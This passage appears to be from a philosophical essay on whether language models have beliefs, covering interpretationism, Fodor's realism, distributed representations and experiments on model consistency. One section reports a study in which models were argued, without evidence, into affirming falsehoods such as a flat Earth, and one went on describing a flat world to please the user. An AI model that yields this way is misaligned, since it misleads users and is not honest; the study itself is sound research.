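As an informal test, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to see the town where he married. All the answers were consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted them without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married there, and that millions of other such attributions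 would work equally well. The pattern was noisy, since the model said Paris in another trial. A single conversation is also weak evidence of predictive success, which needs to be measured systematically.

Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires to language models. Someone taking the intentional stance attributes the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and Frankish thinks a language model has no needs. He therefore credits it with one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game by giving replies that would count as cooperative in human conversation. On his view, a model that appears to advise or warn someone is only making a move in this game.

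Frankish admits that human talk, taken alone, might fit the same description, but argues that we attribute richer desires to people because their words are connected with everything else they do. That argument is weaker for a model that also edits files, runs programs and pursues a task over many steps. If attributing further goals to such a model improved predictions of its behaviour, Frankish's method would give us reason to attribute them.

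Frankish also considers a rival account, in which the model has no belief about Balzac and believes only that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good one to use in the game. He suspects that both accounts would predict the same replies, and says that on a shallow theory they would then be two notations for a single interpretation. An intervention might still show, as in the Eiffel Tower example, that the network tracks what people write and not where things are. On a shallow theory, that would help explain the model's replies but wouldn't make either notation the correct one.

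## The realist answer: beliefs are inner states with content

Frankish suspected that saying the model has a belief about where Balzac married, and saying it has a belief about which sentence suits the chat game, might be two ways of stating the same interpretation. A realist about belief treats them as two hypotheses about what is inside the model, at most one of which is right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) developed the best-known form of this realism, a version of representationalism.

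### The argument from success

Fodor, like Dennett, begins with how well belief psychology works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* quotes an example from his book *Psychosemantics* (1987). A stranger phones Fodor's New York office from Arizona and invites him to lecture next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later and thousands of miles away, the two men meet at the airport. Fodor says that if he didn't arrive, the fault would more likely lie with the airline than with the theory that predicted his arrival. He adds that we can't forecast the weather this well.

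The theory makes these predictions by assuming that people have inner states that are about things (the lecture, the flight) and that cause what they do. Fodor concludes that we have good reason to think such states exist. He is applying scientific realism to the mind, treating beliefs as real in the same sense as electrons.

Like electrons, beliefs then run the risk that a better theory might do without them. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote Fodor's own standard, by which common sense is vindicated if there could be a respectable science whose states can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday belief psychology. Comfortable chairs and Picasso prints exist although no science mentions them, but Jones and colleagues answer on Fodor's behalf that science has a say about beliefs because beliefs matter for what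 they explain. We still call some people phlegmatic although we no longer think that phlegm has anything to do with it. We could likewise go on calling people believers, but if beliefs no longer explained behaviour, their existence wouldn't be worth arguing over.

Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, complains that Fodor's argument is missing a step. Dennett and other opponents of Fodor had praised the predictive power of belief talk for years, but none of them had seen an argument from the claim that we can't do without it to the claim that there are inner states that match it. He points out that Fodor's opening chapter ends with the much weaker advice to hold on to beliefs because we don't know how to give them up.

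Dennett is right that predictive success can't decide between his view and Fodor's realism, since the real patterns he describes would explain that success too. He still thinks Fodor's realism is worth trying as a research strategy, and compares it to early genetics. Biologists treated genes as real items that correspond neatly to stretches of DNA. That turned out to be too simple, but they could hardly have discovered the complications without trying the simple idea first.

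### How a state's causes can follow its content

Fodor has a second argument, which concerns the mechanism. He analyses belief as a relation to a mental representation, an inner item that has a meaning:

$$X \text{ believes that } p \iff \text{there is an } S \text{ such that } S \text{ means that } p \text{ and } X \text{ stands in relation } B \text{ to } S$$

$B$ is whatever relation distinguishes believing something from, say, hoping for it. Philosophers usually speak of a "belief box", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains. To believe that it is raining is to have a representation that means *it is raining* in the belief box, where it serves as a premise in reasoning and combines with desires to produce actions. The same representation in the desire box would be a wish for rain. The box stands for a causal role that psychologists would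 have to discover, not a literal container in the brain.

The analysis doesn't explain how a physical process could move between states in ways that make sense given what those states mean. Fodor's answer comes from Alan Turing's work on computation. Suppose a machine contains the strings "if John ran, then Mary swam" and "John ran", and follows a rule that whenever it has a string of the form "if A, then B" and also the string A, it writes B. It will write "Mary swam". The machine applies the rule using only the shapes of the strings, yet the rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Fodor thinks thought works this way too. In his view, a belief causes what its content would justify because the process depends on the representation's form, which corresponds to its content. Dennett's account in terms of patterns wasn't meant to provide a comparable mechanism and doesn't provide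 one.

Fodor thinks the representations are like sentences, built from parts that recur in different thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we would expect if both thoughts use the same three mental words in a different order. Other realists have proposed that beliefs are more like maps. Maps cannot easily represent thoughts such as "if Domingo does not sing, the concert will be cancelled", because nothing on a map stands for "if". Still, a person can be a realist about inner states without thinking they resemble sentences, so a network without sentence-like representations would not refute realism in general.

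Fodor also doesn't require an explicit representation for everything a person could be said to believe, only for beliefs that take part in causing something. Most readers believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but until now that belief had probably had no effect on their thinking. This gives him a reply to Dennett's story about the chess program that "thinks" it should get its queen out early. The program represents positions on the board but never uses a rule about bringing out the queen, so it needs no representation of one, even if its code makes the early queen inevitable. By the same reasoning, training might give a language model a firm habit of agreeing with its users without giving it any belief that it ought to agree.

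### The right behaviour with the wrong insides

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaving intelligently isn't enough to be intelligent. There are finitely many possible typed conversations of a limited length, and programmers list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block said that it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

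In 1983, Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that looks and moves like a human being but has a radio link in place of a brain. A computer on Mars controls its every movement, using an enormous but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human with a given history would do in response to a given stimulus. The body therefore behaves just as a person would in any circumstances. Peacocke expects readers to agree that it has no beliefs, even though an observer who takes the intentional stance toward it will always predict its behavior correctly.

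Dennett's main reply to Block is that such machines are impossible in practice. If the judge has 1,000 sensible things to type at each of 20 turns, the list needs a reply for each of $1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$ sequences, and the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. Anything that really converses like a person must therefore do something cleverer than look up replies in a list, and Dennett gives little weight to exceptions that could never exist.

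The distance between Peacocke's body and its controller on Mars shouldn't matter to Dennett. In his own story *Where Am I?* (1978), surgeons keep his brain in a vat in Houston while it controls his body by radio, and he goes on having beliefs. The body and its controller form one system, so Peacocke's example depends on the stored list, which is again far too long to exist.

Block anticipated the point about size. He replied that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. This seems right, at least for claims of that kind. If someone built the table, the intentional stance would predict its behaviour better than any other practical method, so it would be a believer by Dennett's official standard. Someone who finds that absurd already thinks that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how it produces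 its behaviour.

The examples are weaker as an argument about actual language models. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{94}$ forms. Even if nearly all of these are gibberish, a network with a few trillion weights can't store a separate reply for each of the rest, so it has to compute its answers from something more compact. But Block's worry can still apply to a single answer, because a model may well have memorised particular passages. A correct reply about the Eiffel Tower might come from a stored phrase that the network can't use in any other way, and a researcher has to test other prompts or examine the mechanism to find out.

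### Solving for Karl

If beliefs are inner states, an interpreter should be allowed to examine those states. Davidson and David Lewis disagreed about this in the 1970s. Davidson had asked how someone with no prior knowledge of a stranger's beliefs or language could work out what the stranger believes and means, a task he called radical interpretation. Chalmers describes how Lewis restated the problem in 1974 with an imaginary man called Karl. We start with only $P$, the complete facts about Karl as a physical system, and must work out his beliefs, desires and language from them.

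Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour to go on, while Lewis's has the physical facts about Karl, including his movements, the noises he makes and everything that happens in his brain. Suppose an ordinary man and Peacocke's remotely controlled body behave identically for a lifetime. Davidson's interpreter gets the same data from both and has to interpret them the same way. For Lewis, the physical facts $P$ differ between the two, so the solution may differ as well.

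Evidence from inside Karl's head still has to be interpreted, and Lewis proposed principles to constrain which beliefs and desires we attribute to him. Two of these are that Karl should mostly believe what his evidence supports, and that his beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. They are close to the assumptions behind Dennett's intentional stance, and neither mentions neurons. Lewis also did not require a separate item in Karl's head for each belief, so his realism was less demanding than Fodor's. He disagreed with Dennett about what to conclude when two interpretations satisfy every known principle equally well. Dennett accepts such a tie as final in the case of Ella. Lewis wrote that if anyone proved such a tie to him, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

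That was a declaration of faith, as Lewis more or less admitted, but it gives researchers a reason to keep looking where Dennett would see nothing left to find. Looking is also more practical now than it was for Karl. Lewis said that interpreting Karl from full physical information was not a real-life task, because nobody has that information about a person. Chalmers proposes a version for AI, which he calls computational interpretation. The interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, adds the relevant facts about its surroundings, and works out its attitudes. Nobody yet has the principles for getting from those facts to attitudes, and in particular there is no agreed theory of what gives an inner state its content.

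### A network with nowhere to put a belief

On Fodor's kind of realism, it could also turn out that language models have no beliefs, and perhaps that people have none either. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs. They took no position on whether memory does work that way.

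Ramsey and colleagues first set out what common sense requires of a belief. It must have a meaning, help to cause behaviour and other beliefs, and be functionally discrete, which means that it can come and go, and act or fail to act, separately from other beliefs. They call this cluster of assumptions propositional modularity. In one example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train, Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about whether Clouseau used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

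Older computer models of memory fit the assumptions easily. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing any other proposition, and can check whether a particular search activated it.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that seemed not to fit this account. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions, each coded as a string of ones and zeros. The first eight digits stood for the animal and the last eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Ten propositions were true, such as "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have fins". An algorithm adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network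 had done more than memorise these propositions, because it also correctly classified two that were not among the 16, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

A fully connected network of this size has 68 weights and five biases (constants that the hidden and output units add to their totals). Every answer depends on many of these numbers, each of which also affects many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" contributed to a given answer, because no part of the network is that representation.

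They trained Network B in the same way with one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add one node. But the weights of the two networks differed throughout, and one could not identify any particular difference as the new belief. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and one could train indefinitely many others that do. But according to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks have nothing in common that one could state in terms of weights and units. In common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural group about which there are laws, whereas in a theory of networks they would be an arbitrary collection.

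Ramsey and colleagues object to the obvious reply that a belief might be the pattern of activity on the hidden units. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produced the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and no other proposition produced quite the same four. They point out that such a pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. People also hold a great many beliefs at once, while the network shows only one pattern at a time. A belief might instead be the standing disposition to produce the pattern. But the same weights underlie Clouseau's disposition about the train and his disposition about the hotel, so we couldn't say that the first was at work on one occasion and the second on another.

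Even if all this is correct, it doesn't follow that beliefs don't exist. Chemists concluded that there was no phlogiston, but when astronomers after Copernicus rejected Ptolemy's account of the planets, nobody concluded that there were no planets. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for distinguishing the two kinds of case. They rely on a judgement that weights and units are too different from beliefs to be beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues against their conclusion by comparison with physics. Quantum theory has no place for tables and chairs, but that doesn't show that there aren't any. The comparison helps Dennett more than Fodor, because a chair doesn't have to be a cause recognised by some science, whereas Fodor held that beliefs exist only if they are causes of that sort.

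The argument about natural groupings is weaker. Ramsey and colleagues credit Fodor with suggesting it, but his own work shows why it is weak. He had argued since the 1970s that the categories of psychology or economics look like jumbles when described in terms of physics, and are no less legitimate for that. Ramsey and colleagues therefore have to say that network models compete with belief psychology at the same level, as the kinetic theory of heat competed with the theory that heat is a fluid, and don't merely implement it. A language model's network is itself the system in question, so researchers have to find out whether it implements anything more belief-like, and can't settle that by deciding how to read a theory.

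### Spread out but separable

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no proof that networks like theirs lacked a hidden, functionally discrete way of storing propositions, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely to exist.

Linear algebra shows at least that it is possible. Take a simplified layer with four stored weights, $w = (2, 1, 2, 1)$. Suppose that the question about dogs and fur produces the activation vector $k_1 = \tfrac12(1, 1, 1, 1)$, that the question about fish and gills produces $k_2 = \tfrac12(1, -1, 1, -1)$, and that the network answers "true" when $w \cdot k$ is positive. The two scores are 3 and 1, so it accepts both propositions, and every weight contributes to both scores. Now subtract $4k_1$ from the weights:

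$$w' = (2, 1, 2, 1) - (2, 2, 2, 2) = (0, -1, 0, -1)$$

All four weights have changed. The score for dogs and fur is now −1, so the network rejects that proposition, but the score for fish and gills is still 1. Like Henry, the network has lost one item and kept the other, although neither was stored in any particular place.

The example also bears on Clouseau. The original weights are the sum $3k_1 + k_2$. When the question is about dogs, the second part adds nothing, because $k_2 \cdot k_1 = 0$, so one can say that the stored item about dogs produced the answer and the item about fish played no part. A network can therefore spread its information over all its weights and still have separable stored items, provided the vectors for different items are close to perpendicular. Network A had only four hidden units for its 16 propositions, so at most four directions in its hidden layer could be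 perpendicular to one another. Large language models have thousands of dimensions in each layer, which leaves much more room, though they also have far more to store.

Experiments on trained networks suggest that some of them use separable states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a network that learned to play Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the activations so that one square read as white instead of black, the network's moves fit the altered board. Each of these states has a plausible meaning and a causal role, and researchers can alter one square's state at a time. A single activation vector carries information about many squares, so a network that shows only one pattern at a time can still be in many meaningful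 states at once.

That weakens the argument considerably for active states, but less for standing beliefs, which were the subject of the 1990 paper. A representation that there is a black disc on a certain square lasts only while the network is processing that game. The evidence about lasting knowledge is mixed, and comes from edits to the weights, such as the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. That edit had some of the wider effects of a change of belief but worked in only one direction, and Chalmers notes that such edits also seem sensitive to words, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately. If a network stores the same fact in several places under different wordings, it does have discrete items, but each is narrower than a belief. Ramsey and colleagues were too quick to call questions about separate stored items senseless. Researchers can now ask them, though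 for some facts the answer may still be that nothing in the network is separate in the right way.

### What a realist has to find

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust inner representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. A model can have representations without having beliefs because a representation must meet several further conditions to be a belief. For a realist, "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is correct only if something like the following is true of the model.

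1. It has an inner state, possibly spread over many units, that varies with whether the model takes the tower to be in Paris. Researchers must be able to identify the state by some means other than the answer it is supposed to explain.
2. The state helps to cause what the model does, by a route that the network uses when nobody is intervening.
3. The state is about the tower and the city. A state that is about which sentences people write would make a different attribution correct. It must also be possible for the state to be false.
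4. It plays the part of a belief. The model might have a state with the same content because it is supposing something for the sake of argument, telling a story, or keeping track of what the user thinks.
5. Its effects follow its content. Together with the information that Paris is in France, it should lead the model to put the tower in France, and it should work from "Paris" to the tower as well as from the tower to "Paris", and in other wordings and languages.
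6. It can change, or lie idle, while unrelated beliefs stay as they are. Fodor and common sense both need this condition. A realist who follows Lewis may be able to do without it, since Lewis asks only that the physical facts as a whole determine what Karl believes.
7. If the belief is a lasting one, something in the weights persists between conversations and brings about the active state when the subject comes up.

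## Testing an attribution by how well it predicts behaviour

Frankish supported his attribution to ChatGPT with its answers to a few questions about Balzac's wedding, but in another trial the model gave a different answer. With so few answers, an interpreter can dismiss whatever doesn't fit as noise. In a stricter test, the interpreter would infer a belief from some of a model's answers, use it to predict the answers to other questions, and count the wrong predictions over hundreds of cases. Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, ran a test of this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

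### One number behind sixteen answers

Each case concerns something that is either true or false. In the medical cases, the model reads a US health survey profile of someone who may or may not have chronic kidney disease. In others, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the rest, it reads about a social science experiment and judges whether one condition had a higher average result than the other.

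Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases from each of these three domains and put 16 questions about each case to nine models. Three questions asked how likely the outcome was, once as a number, once on a five-point scale and once as a choice between five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 also told the model how to decide, in one of three ways. In the first, the model should screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 10%. In the second, it should assume that missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. In the third, it can accept a bet that wins nine points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise.

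These three instructions are equivalent for anyone who only wants the best average result. If $z$ is the probability of disease, a bet that wins $r$ points if the disease is present and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when $rz > 1 - z$, or $z > 1/(r+1)$. With $r = 9$, that threshold is 10%. Smolin and Wilder also used 2, 4 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20% and 5%.

Their hypothesis is that one number, the model's degree of belief $z$, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They link it to each yes-or-no decision $a_j$ by

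$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where the logit of a probability $x$ is the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The number $\alpha_j$ reflects how readily the model says yes to question $j$, and $\beta_j$ how sharply its answer depends on the belief. If $\beta_j$ is large, the model says no to nearly every case below a certain threshold and yes to nearly every case above it. If it is close to zero, the belief hardly matters. Smolin and Wilder treat the probability that the model states as a noisy reading of $z$ that is right on average, which fixes the scale.

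### From two answers to a bet

Suppose a model has answered two questions about whether to screen a patient. In the first, it was told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%, and it chose to screen. In the second, it chose not to screen after being told that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test, which implies a threshold of 20%. Will it accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise?

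When a question implies a threshold $\tau$, Smolin and Wilder can use a version of the link with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every framing:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)]$$

For simplicity, let $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 4$, and suppose the belief can only be 5%, 15% or 40%, each equally likely at the start. If the belief is 15% and the threshold is 10%, the right-hand side is $4 \times (-1.73 + 2.20)$, or about 1.85, so the chance of a yes is 86%. The other entries come from the same formula.

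| Possible belief | Chance of "screen" at 10% | Chance of "don't screen" at 20% | Probability of this belief after both answers | Chance of accepting the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 99.8% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 86.4% | 80.1% | 91.2% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 99.9% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 76.0% |

Each entry in the fourth column is the product of the entries in the second and third, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding. The average of the last column, weighted by the fourth, gives a 3% chance that the model accepts the bet. Before the model had answered anything, the chance was 26%.

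With $\beta = 0.5$, the chance of accepting the bet would have been 38% both before and after the same two answers, so we would have learned almost nothing from them. Such a system might have something like a belief, but attributing it would hardly help us predict the system's behaviour.

### What the restrictions rule out

A single number can encode any sequence of answers if we are free to choose how to read it. Suppose a system answers yes, no, yes, yes. We can set $z = 0.1011$ and say that the $j$th digit after the point determines the $j$th answer. The same method works for any system, even one that answers by tossing a coin, and nobody would call the number a belief.

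The link prevents this because a higher $z$ must make a yes more likely for every decision. Without noise, each of the 13 yes-or-no decisions would have a threshold on the same line, and $z$ could produce at most 14 of the $2^{13}$, or 8,192, possible patterns of answers. Noise allows the others but makes most of them improbable. The answers must also be independent given $z$, so $z$ has to account for any correlation between them. When Smolin and Wilder loosened these restrictions, by adding a second hidden number or by letting the link bend, the predictions hardly improved.

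### How well the predictions did

Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases for testing and fitted the link on others. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood questions and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions mainly by how often they put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variance in their answers. Overall, scores rose with general capability, and less capable models scored much lower.

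But the decisions might be correlated for a simpler reason. If a model said yes more often for older patients, all its medical answers would be correlated, and the patient's age would predict them as well as any belief. Smolin and Wilder's harder tests make it unlikely that a habit like this fully explains the results. They fitted the link on two framings and predicted the third, fitted it on two domains and predicted the third, and then did both at once. These predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models but were much worse for the weaker ones. A habit of going by age would not carry over from kidney patients to werewolves, or predict how a model will respond to a change in the odds of a bet.

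Weaker models were also less consistent between equivalent framings, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow a stated threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models compared in detail, followed the thresholds in its instructions most closely. Smolin and Wilder still think weaker models can have degrees of belief of a sort, which influence all their answers but aren't on the scale of probabilities. For the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive benefit of all the other answers combined. The poor agreement between formats that Ghosh and colleagues found came from small models, so the two results are compatible.

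Every prompt told the model to give its reasoning first, which limits what the design shows about the model's states before it starts to write. A capable model could write down an estimate and then apply the instruction to it, and its answers would agree because it arrived at a similar estimate each time.

### When someone argues with the model

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) studied what happens when someone argues with a model, which the previous experiments did not test. They use "core belief" to mean one that so much else depends on that people usually keep it even when they can't answer an argument against it. They tried to talk 16 models out of five candidate core beliefs, including that the Earth is round, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4.

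Sokol and colleagues used prompts that contained no evidence against the beliefs. In some, they appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust the user over its training data. In others, they argued that a model only repeats patterns and so doesn't know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised its way of arguing. For every model, they found conversations in which it affirmed a falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement. Models available in October 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some of the models tested in February 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals. They gave way after conceding that they couldn't validate their own reasoning without circularity, and then accepting that this left them no grounds to reject any particular claim.

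This result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's apparently opposite finding, because the two studies measured different things. Smolin and Wilder measured how well a model's answers usually fit together. Sokol and colleagues looked for a breaking point, and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of five runs. They don't report how often it happened, or how often the model endorsed the falsehood instead of suspending judgement. A model could easily do well on the first test and badly on the second. A belief also doesn't have to be a core belief. Someone who believes that a friend lives in Germany will drop the belief when she hears that he has moved.

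Sokol and colleagues also report that models kept their position as long as they could produce a rebuttal and gave way when they could not. People often treat contested opinions this way, so anyone who attributes such opinions to a model will predict its behaviour in these conversations fairly well. It would be a mistake to expect the model to defend a claim about the Earth's shape as stubbornly as a person would, although Sokol and colleagues did not test people in the same conversations.

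It is harder to say what a model believes after it has agreed that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o then described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp and ships that recede without dipping below the horizon. Its belief might have changed during the conversation, or it might have been playing along. One predictive test is to ask it, in the same conversation, to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago. If it uses the ordinary route and flying time, the better attribution is that it believes the Earth is round and wants to please the user. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model might play along without saying so.

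### It is raining, but I don't believe it

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. A system that understood this would understand something about how speech relates to belief. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on such sentences, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several of Google's Gemma 4 models.

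At first the models did well. They generally rated Moore's sentences less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than contradictions, as people do. They also distinguished asserting from reciting. When a speaker, Robin, read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added that she didn't believe it, the models accepted her words more often than when she asserted them. The increase was 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off, compared with 6 and 15 for ordinary sentences in the same story.

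Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about what a speaker would say. They described Robin in 12 different situations $s$ and asked how likely she was to say each of four sentences $u$. Separately, they gave the models a sentence and asked how likely each situation was. If the second set of answers depends on the first, they should be related by

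$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

where $S$ describes the model's idea of a speaker, $L$ its conclusions as a listener, and $P$ how likely each situation was to begin with. In particular, a listener shouldn't trace a sentence to a situation in which, by its own account, nobody would say it.

Most of the models did that. In one situation, Robin has evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Asked what she would say, the models mostly answered that she would say it isn't safe, and many ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is." Yet when given that sentence, many of the same models said that she might well be in this situation. Turning on reasoning made such mismatches more common. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule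 about the paradox instead of working it out. They acknowledge that written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what produced an answer, but the mismatch is in the answers themselves.

The study concerns how models interpret other people's words, so it doesn't contradict the finding that models' estimates about kidney patients are coherent. It does show that an attribution can predict some of a model's behaviour correctly and related behaviour wrongly. If we assume the model believes that people assert only what they believe, we correctly predict its verdicts on Moore's sentences and many of its answers about what Robin would say, but we wrongly predict what it infers from her words. All three sets of answers fit better with the model believing that Moore's sentences are odd and having separate habits for predicting speakers and interpreting them.

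### The model, the conversation or the character

A user who says "Claude believes that this patient is ill" could mean the trained network, which answers millions of people at once, or whatever she is talking to in this one conversation. The difference matters when two conversations with the same network reach opposite conclusions.

Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" lets people discuss such attributions without first agreeing whether language models have minds. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is defining only quasi-belief. Someone who thinks real belief requires consciousness, or a certain kind of inner state, can still accept that a chatbot quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux.

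Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term covers too much. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that turned people's remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. This objection is less serious under a scheme that makes interpretations compete with other explanations. ELIZA would then have no such quasi-desire, because a description of its stock replies predicts its blunders as well as its questions. Congdon also complains, fairly, that we eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief, but Chalmers's term only postpones that decision.

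Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the bearers of these states are virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than trained models in the abstract or pieces of hardware. The interpretationists Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Goldstein suggests that much of the talk about models playing roles comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs that fits a whole model. If each conversation is a separate agent, we should expect to attribute different beliefs to different conversations.

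Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without giving a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers per model in each domain. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance in a model's answers to the same case. If only the trained network mattered, answers that shared a piece of reasoning would be no more alike than other answers about that case.

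In a second experiment, they inferred the belief from answers that followed one piece of reasoning and predicted answers that followed another. The predictions usually still beat guessing, but they were generally more accurate, sometimes much more, when all the answers followed the same reasoning. So Goldstein and Lederman are right that an interpreter who ignores the conversation loses accuracy, but one who ignores the trained network would have to start from nothing in each conversation. How much the conversation matters probably depends on the subject. A capable model should give Paris as the location of the Eiffel Tower whatever reasoning came before, so attributing that belief to the trained model loses little accuracy. It makes more sense to attribute an estimate about one patient to the conversation that produced it.

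A third candidate is the character that the model plays in a conversation, such as a doctor or a companion. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that any lasting companion is an illusion, because one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the text of the conversation to connect them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character emerges between the user and the model, as each anticipates the other, and is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. It can therefore last through a conversation even if several networks produce its lines.

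They accept that not every character qualifies. When two friends play Dungeons and Dragons as a ruthless queen and a philosophical bard, attributing beliefs to the characters helps to predict the game. But the players' own beliefs and plans predict it more simply and reliably, so there are two minds at the table rather than four. Attributing beliefs to Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away*, doesn't help to predict anything.

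Keeling and Street think that a chatbot's character is different, because no simpler description predicts the conversation as well. But Frankish's account seems to supply one. If the model has a single basic desire to play the chat game, it resembles the friend at the table and its character resembles the bard. Suppose a model playing a medieval physician recommends bloodletting for a fever, and the user then says that her own child has a fever. An interpreter who knows only what the physician believes will expect more bloodletting, while one who thinks the model is playing a part will expect it to drop the part and give modern advice. With current chatbots, the second prediction seems more likely to be right. Where a model never leaves its role, this test can't distinguish between the two descriptions, and Keeling and Street's case is stronger.

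### What a successful prediction is evidence of

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. They judge an explanation of behaviour by its accuracy, the range of circumstances in which it makes predictions, and how easy those predictions are to derive. Attributing to the lectern a wish to stay put fails this test because it predicts nothing new. But if someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model will say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. These answers are easy to predict if we assume the model believes what it was told, and nobody could predict them from its weights.

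They think a model can make some errors and still have beliefs. If the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu constantly contradicted one another, there would be no belief about Lu to attribute to it, and if its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, it would have no beliefs at all.

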